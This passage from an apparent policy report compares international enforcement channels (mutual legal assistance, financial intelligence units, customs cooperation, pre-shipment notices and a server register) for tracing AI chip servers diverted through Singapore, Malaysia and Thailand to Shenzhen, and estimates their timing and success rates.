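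FIUs rarely publish response times, but Singapore's does. Its procedures call for an answer to urgent requests within seven days, and it answers more than 98% of non-urgent requests within 60 days, according to FATF. For ordinary requests, the table uses Egmont's standard of 30 business days, or 42 calendar days. Other countries answered 86% of Singapore's requests, and the table uses this rate for all three countries.

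The true rate on this route could be higher. Singapore's FIU answered 97% of the requests it received. Thailand's Anti-Money Laundering Office answered all 167 in the 2018 fiscal year, according to its *Number of Exchange Information with Foreign Agencies (Fiscal Year 2018)*. With those two rates and 86% for Malaysia, the chance of a complete chain is 83%. But a reply counts even if it contains nothing useful, and some foreign authorities told FATF that Singapore's replies lacked transaction details.

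There are no comparable figures for customs requests, so the table uses figures from Singapore's police and other law enforcement agencies. These agencies aim to answer simple foreign requests within seven working days and complex ones within a month, and they executed 84% of the requests that came through INTERPOL. The telephone row is based on the assumption that an official answers within a day and immediately agrees that BIS may pass the answer on.

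The last three rows describe systems that don't exist for AI chips. The automatic exchange row assumes that all four governments share export declarations every night and that 80% of declarations describe the cargo honestly. The notice system row uses the EU's 15 working days and assumes that every seller gives notice and that 85% of notices are opened, as in PEN Online. The register row assumes that the register lists 90% of servers.

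### Which deadlines each design meets

| Design | Flight (2 days) | Installation (28 days) | Loss of value (274 days) | Usable as evidence | Coverage of this route | Power to hold the servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | No | No | Yes, narrowly | Yes | All three countries can help, though Singapore has no general treaty with the United States | Through a local court order, which takes too long |
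| FIU, ordinary | No | No | Yes | Normally not | All three countries | No, though some FIUs can suspend payments |
| FIU, urgent | No | Only if asked all at once | Yes | Normally not | All three countries | No, though some FIUs can suspend payments |
| Customs, written | No | Only if asked all at once | Yes | Yes, where the agreement allows it | Singapore and Malaysia, but apparently no US agreement with Thailand | Yes, under local law |
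| Customs, telephone | Only if asked all at once | Yes | Yes | After written confirmation and certified copies | Same as for written requests | Yes, under local law |
| Automatic exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes | After certified copies | No existing exchange covers it | Yes, under local law |
| Notice before shipment | Yes, if someone objects before departure | Yes | Yes | After certified copies | The first hop, and later ones only if the sellers give notice | The exporting country can refuse to release the servers |
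| Register query | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a lead to the invoices | Registered servers only | None without customs |

Of the existing channels, only telephone calls between customs officers have a realistic chance of catching the servers in Bangkok, and even these would come a day too late for the flight if BIS had to call the three countries in turn. The United States doesn't appear to have a customs agreement with Thailand, where the call is most urgent. Malaysian customs could make that call under the regional ASEAN agreement, but somebody would have to persuade it to do so on the first day.

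The times for asking every country at once are also harder to achieve than the table suggests. On Monday, BIS doesn't know that Malaysia and Thailand are involved. It could send the same question to every likely transit state, but it has only the Singapore company's name and a list of serial numbers. The Singapore company won't appear in Thai files if the Malaysian firm made the sale, and customs declarations usually leave out serial numbers. If a prosecutor sent the question through MLA, the receiving country would probably reject it as a fishing expedition. Recording serial numbers on export declarations would save time in existing channels as well, because every country could search for the same servers on the same day.

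### One refusal or one false record

If Malaysia refuses to answer and BIS is asking the countries in turn, the trace stops there and BIS never asks Thailand. If BIS asks all three at once, it can work around the refusal, because the countries on both sides of a border record each crossing. Singapore's export declaration names the Malaysian buyer, and Thailand's import declaration names the Malaysian seller.

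Asking Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at once also improves the odds of tracing the shipment when none of them has refused in advance. BIS needs Thailand's answer because China won't supply its own records of the last hop, but either Singapore or Malaysia can show how the servers got to Malaysia. If each country has an 80% chance of replying, the chance of getting enough answers is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or 77%, compared with 51% when all three have to answer. If Malaysia is certain to refuse, the chance is still 64%. Investigators still have to show that both sets of papers concern the same 40 servers, which is much easier with serial numbers.

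A refusal by Thailand would hinder the trace more, since only Thailand can name the buyer in Shenzhen. BIS would know from Malaysia's export declaration that the servers went to Bangkok, but not whether they were still there.

Now suppose all three countries answer, but the Malaysian seller declared a buyer in Indonesia instead of Thailand. BIS asks Indonesia, learns that nothing arrived, and has to start again from Malaysia. This adds at least one more request, so the total rises from 36 days to 48 for urgent FIU requests, from 39 to 52 for written customs requests, and from 252 to 336 for MLA, which is then too slow for even the last deadline.

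Automatic exchange would expose the false buyer within days if Indonesia took part, because Indonesia's import records would contain no matching arrival. It would miss a cargo that both firms described as "computer components". A register query would expose that cargo however it was described, but only if an officer opened the crate.

### When most alerts are wrong

Customs officers can't open every crate, so they use software to pick out suspicious ones. If smuggling is rare, most of the software's alerts will be wrong even when it is fairly accurate.

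Kuo and Chou, in *Manifest Monitoring Model as Support for Customs Risk Management*, trained a neural network on 176,869 Taiwanese import manifests and found six factors that predict smuggling. Their model was about 83% accurate in a test on 2019 data. Accuracy can be misleading here, because if one shipment in 250 contains contraband, a program that never raises an alert is right 99.6% of the time.

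It is more useful to know what share of smuggled shipments and what share of lawful ones the software flags. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* uses both rates to review how American customs selects cargo for inspection.

Nobody knows what share of the computer hardware leaving Southeast Asia is diverted AI servers, but the share of lorries at Calais with people hidden inside can serve as a stand-in. That share was roughly 0.4% of the about 900,000 lorries that passed through the port in the year to April 2008, according to *Comparing Decison Support Tools for Cargo Screening Processes* (2013).

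Suppose 10,000 consignments of computer hardware leave an airport, 40 of them (0.4%) contain diverted AI servers, and the software flags 83% of the diverted consignments and wrongly flags 17% of the lawful ones. Both flagging rates are assumptions, because the overall accuracy Kuo and Chou report doesn't establish either.

| | Diverted | Lawful | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
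| All consignments | 40 | 9,960 | |
| Flagged by the software | 33 | 1,693 | 2% |
| Flagged, and in conflict with the register | 30 | 17 | 64% |

Without a register, customs would hold about 51 lawful consignments for every diverted one. Importers would complain, and officers would soon ignore the alerts. The last row shows the result if a register query confirms 90% of the diverted consignments and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, mostly because of typing errors. Customs could then hold 47 consignments, about two-thirds of them diverted.

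French officers at Calais used a similar second test to find people hidden in lorries, though some still got through. They scanned every lorry, and if a soft-sided one looked suspicious, they checked the air inside for carbon dioxide before opening it.

The second test takes little work only if officers don't have to open 1,726 crates to read the serial numbers. Exporters could list the numbers on the air waybill, and software could check them against the register before officers handled the cargo. Smugglers would leave the numbers out or copy them from lawful servers, but officers could then concentrate on heavy crates with no listed numbers and on numbers that appeared twice.

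Intelligence about the buyers helps in a different way, by narrowing the search. If bank reports limit it to companies that divert 5% of what they ship, the same software is right about 20% of the time instead of 2%.

### Powers to hold goods on their way through

A correct alert on Wednesday morning helps only if Thai customs has the legal power to keep the servers off the plane. That power may depend on whether the servers are being exported from Thailand or only passing through. WorldECR's *Dual use Export Controls in International Transit and Transhipment*, a country-by-country guide, also distinguishes two ways of passing through, transit and transhipment. For example, French goods are in transit while a lorry carries them across Belgium, and they are transhipped when workers move them from the lorry to a US-bound ship in Hamburg. According to the guide, many jurisdictions have no special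 regime for dual-use goods passing through, so officers have to rely on general customs law.

In the example, a Thai firm bought the servers and is exporting them, so customs can use its ordinary export powers. A careful smuggler could avoid this by having the Malaysian firm send the servers to Shenzhen with only a change of planes in Bangkok.

International trade law also protects goods in transit. Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) guarantees freedom of transit and forbids unnecessary delays, unless the shipment doesn't comply with the transit country's customs rules. From 2008, Dutch authorities seized several shipments of generic medicines, mostly from India and bound for South America, because they suspected patent and trademark infringement. *Seizure of 'Goods in Transit'* reports that the medicines weren't protected in either the country of origin or the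 destination, and argues that the debate over the seizures paid too little attention to Article V.

A server that changes planes in Bangkok raises a similar problem. Owning it is legal in China, and the objection comes from American law. Malaysia could rely on its permit rule, which covers chips in transit. To intervene, Thailand would need a comparable rule, a false declaration or a breach of its own dual-use controls. GATT also has a security exception, but it protects a country's own essential security interests, so Thailand would have to explain why chips in Shenzhen threaten Thai security.

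British practice is close to what a short hold would require. Border officers there can detain goods that lack an export licence or when they have concerns about the end user, according to 2 Hare Court (2026), a London barristers' chambers. They therefore don't have to prove a violation first. The U.S. Code lets American officers seize and detain goods if there is probable cause to believe that somebody is exporting them unlawfully. But the first hop was licensed, so they had no obvious reason to detain the chips in California, and they can't use this power at an airport in Bangkok.

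A hold also has to be tolerable for lawful traders. King's College London's *Best practices for strategic trade control enforcement at ports* (2023) calls for a compromise between enforcement agencies and the companies that move goods. For AI servers, a reasonable compromise would be for customs to limit holds to 72 hours, give a written reason and release the goods automatically unless it finds a breach of local law in that time. That is long enough to query a register, call the licensing agency and speak to the owner, but not to complete an FIU request, which takes 12 days in the model even when urgent.

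Customs might sometimes get a shipment held without the power to order it. Singapore's FIU can't suspend a payment, but in 2022 it alerted a bank and the police to about $7.5 million from an email scam. The bank held the money while the police investigated, and the victim got all of it back within the week, according to FATF. An airline or freight forwarder could agree to leave a crate for the next flight. King's College London already wants freight forwarders to check that they aren't helping to break trade controls. But a bank has its own legal duties to act on suspicion, while a forwarder in Bangkok may fear a lawsuit from its customer.

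### Combining the designs

Each design works best at a different time, so governments could use them in sequence.

1. Before the servers leave California, the United States sends Singapore a notice with the buyer's name and the serial numbers. Singapore has 15 working days to check the buyer.
2. During those three weeks, FIUs look into who owns and pays the buyer. An urgent request takes 12 days in the model, which is too slow at an airport but soon enough here.
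3. At each later border, customs checks the serial numbers of suspicious crates against the register.
4. If the register lists a server as installed in Singapore, customs holds it for up to 72 hours and looks for a breach of local law that would justify a seizure.
5. Prosecutors use MLA to collect evidence for a trial, once the servers can no longer leave.

Each extra country on the route is one more government that has to answer when investigators send requests, but it gives officers another chance to stop the servers when customs checks them at every border.

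Suppose somebody reads 85% of the notices, and a check of the buyer exposes a front company 30% of the time. The notice then stops about 26% of diversions. Suppose that at each of the three later borders, customs selects the right crate 20% of the time, the register contains 90% of servers, and officers hold the crate 80% of the time. Each border then stops about 14% of the diverted shipments that reach it. Together, the notice and the three borders would stop about 53%. If a tip raises the chance of selecting the right crate in Bangkok to 80%, the total rises to 77%.

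These numbers are invented, except for the share of notices that somebody reads, so the totals are only an illustration. The totals also assume that each check fails independently, but a smuggler who puts convincing false serial numbers on all 40 servers could get past every border the same way.

| Step | Legal power it needs | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before shipment | A duty to notify the importing country, and permission to share details from licence applications | An agreement that covers AI chips |
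| FIU leads on the buyers | Grounds for suspicion under local law, and consent to give the answer to licensing officers | In many countries, a clear link between export control violations and money laundering |
| Register query | A duty on owners to record sales, and a right for foreign customs services to search | The register and both legal powers |
| 72-hour hold | Power to detain exports and goods in transit on suspicion | A clear basis in Singapore and Thailand when the only suspected breach is of American law |
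| MLA for trial | An offence in both countries and, for many records, a court order | Little, apart from a general US treaty with Singapore and reliable deadlines |

The register is the largest missing piece, but governments could start without it. The notice would already contain the serial numbers, so Singapore could share them with Malaysian and Thai customs as a list of servers that should still be in Singapore. Officers could then check crates against the list. A lawful resale would make the list out of date, but that is tolerable if the worst consequence is a 72-hour hold.

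The power to hold goods may be harder to arrange, because Singapore and Thailand would have to change their own rules to help enforce another country's. If both countries followed Malaysia's model and required a local permit to export or tranship AI servers, their officers would be enforcing local law, and American requests for evidence would pass the dual criminality test more easily.

If customs seizes the servers, they would lose nearly half their value, measured as a share of quarterly sales, during the 252 days the three MLA requests take. So the country holding them would also need the power to sell them to an approved buyer before the trial and keep the money until a court decided who should get it.
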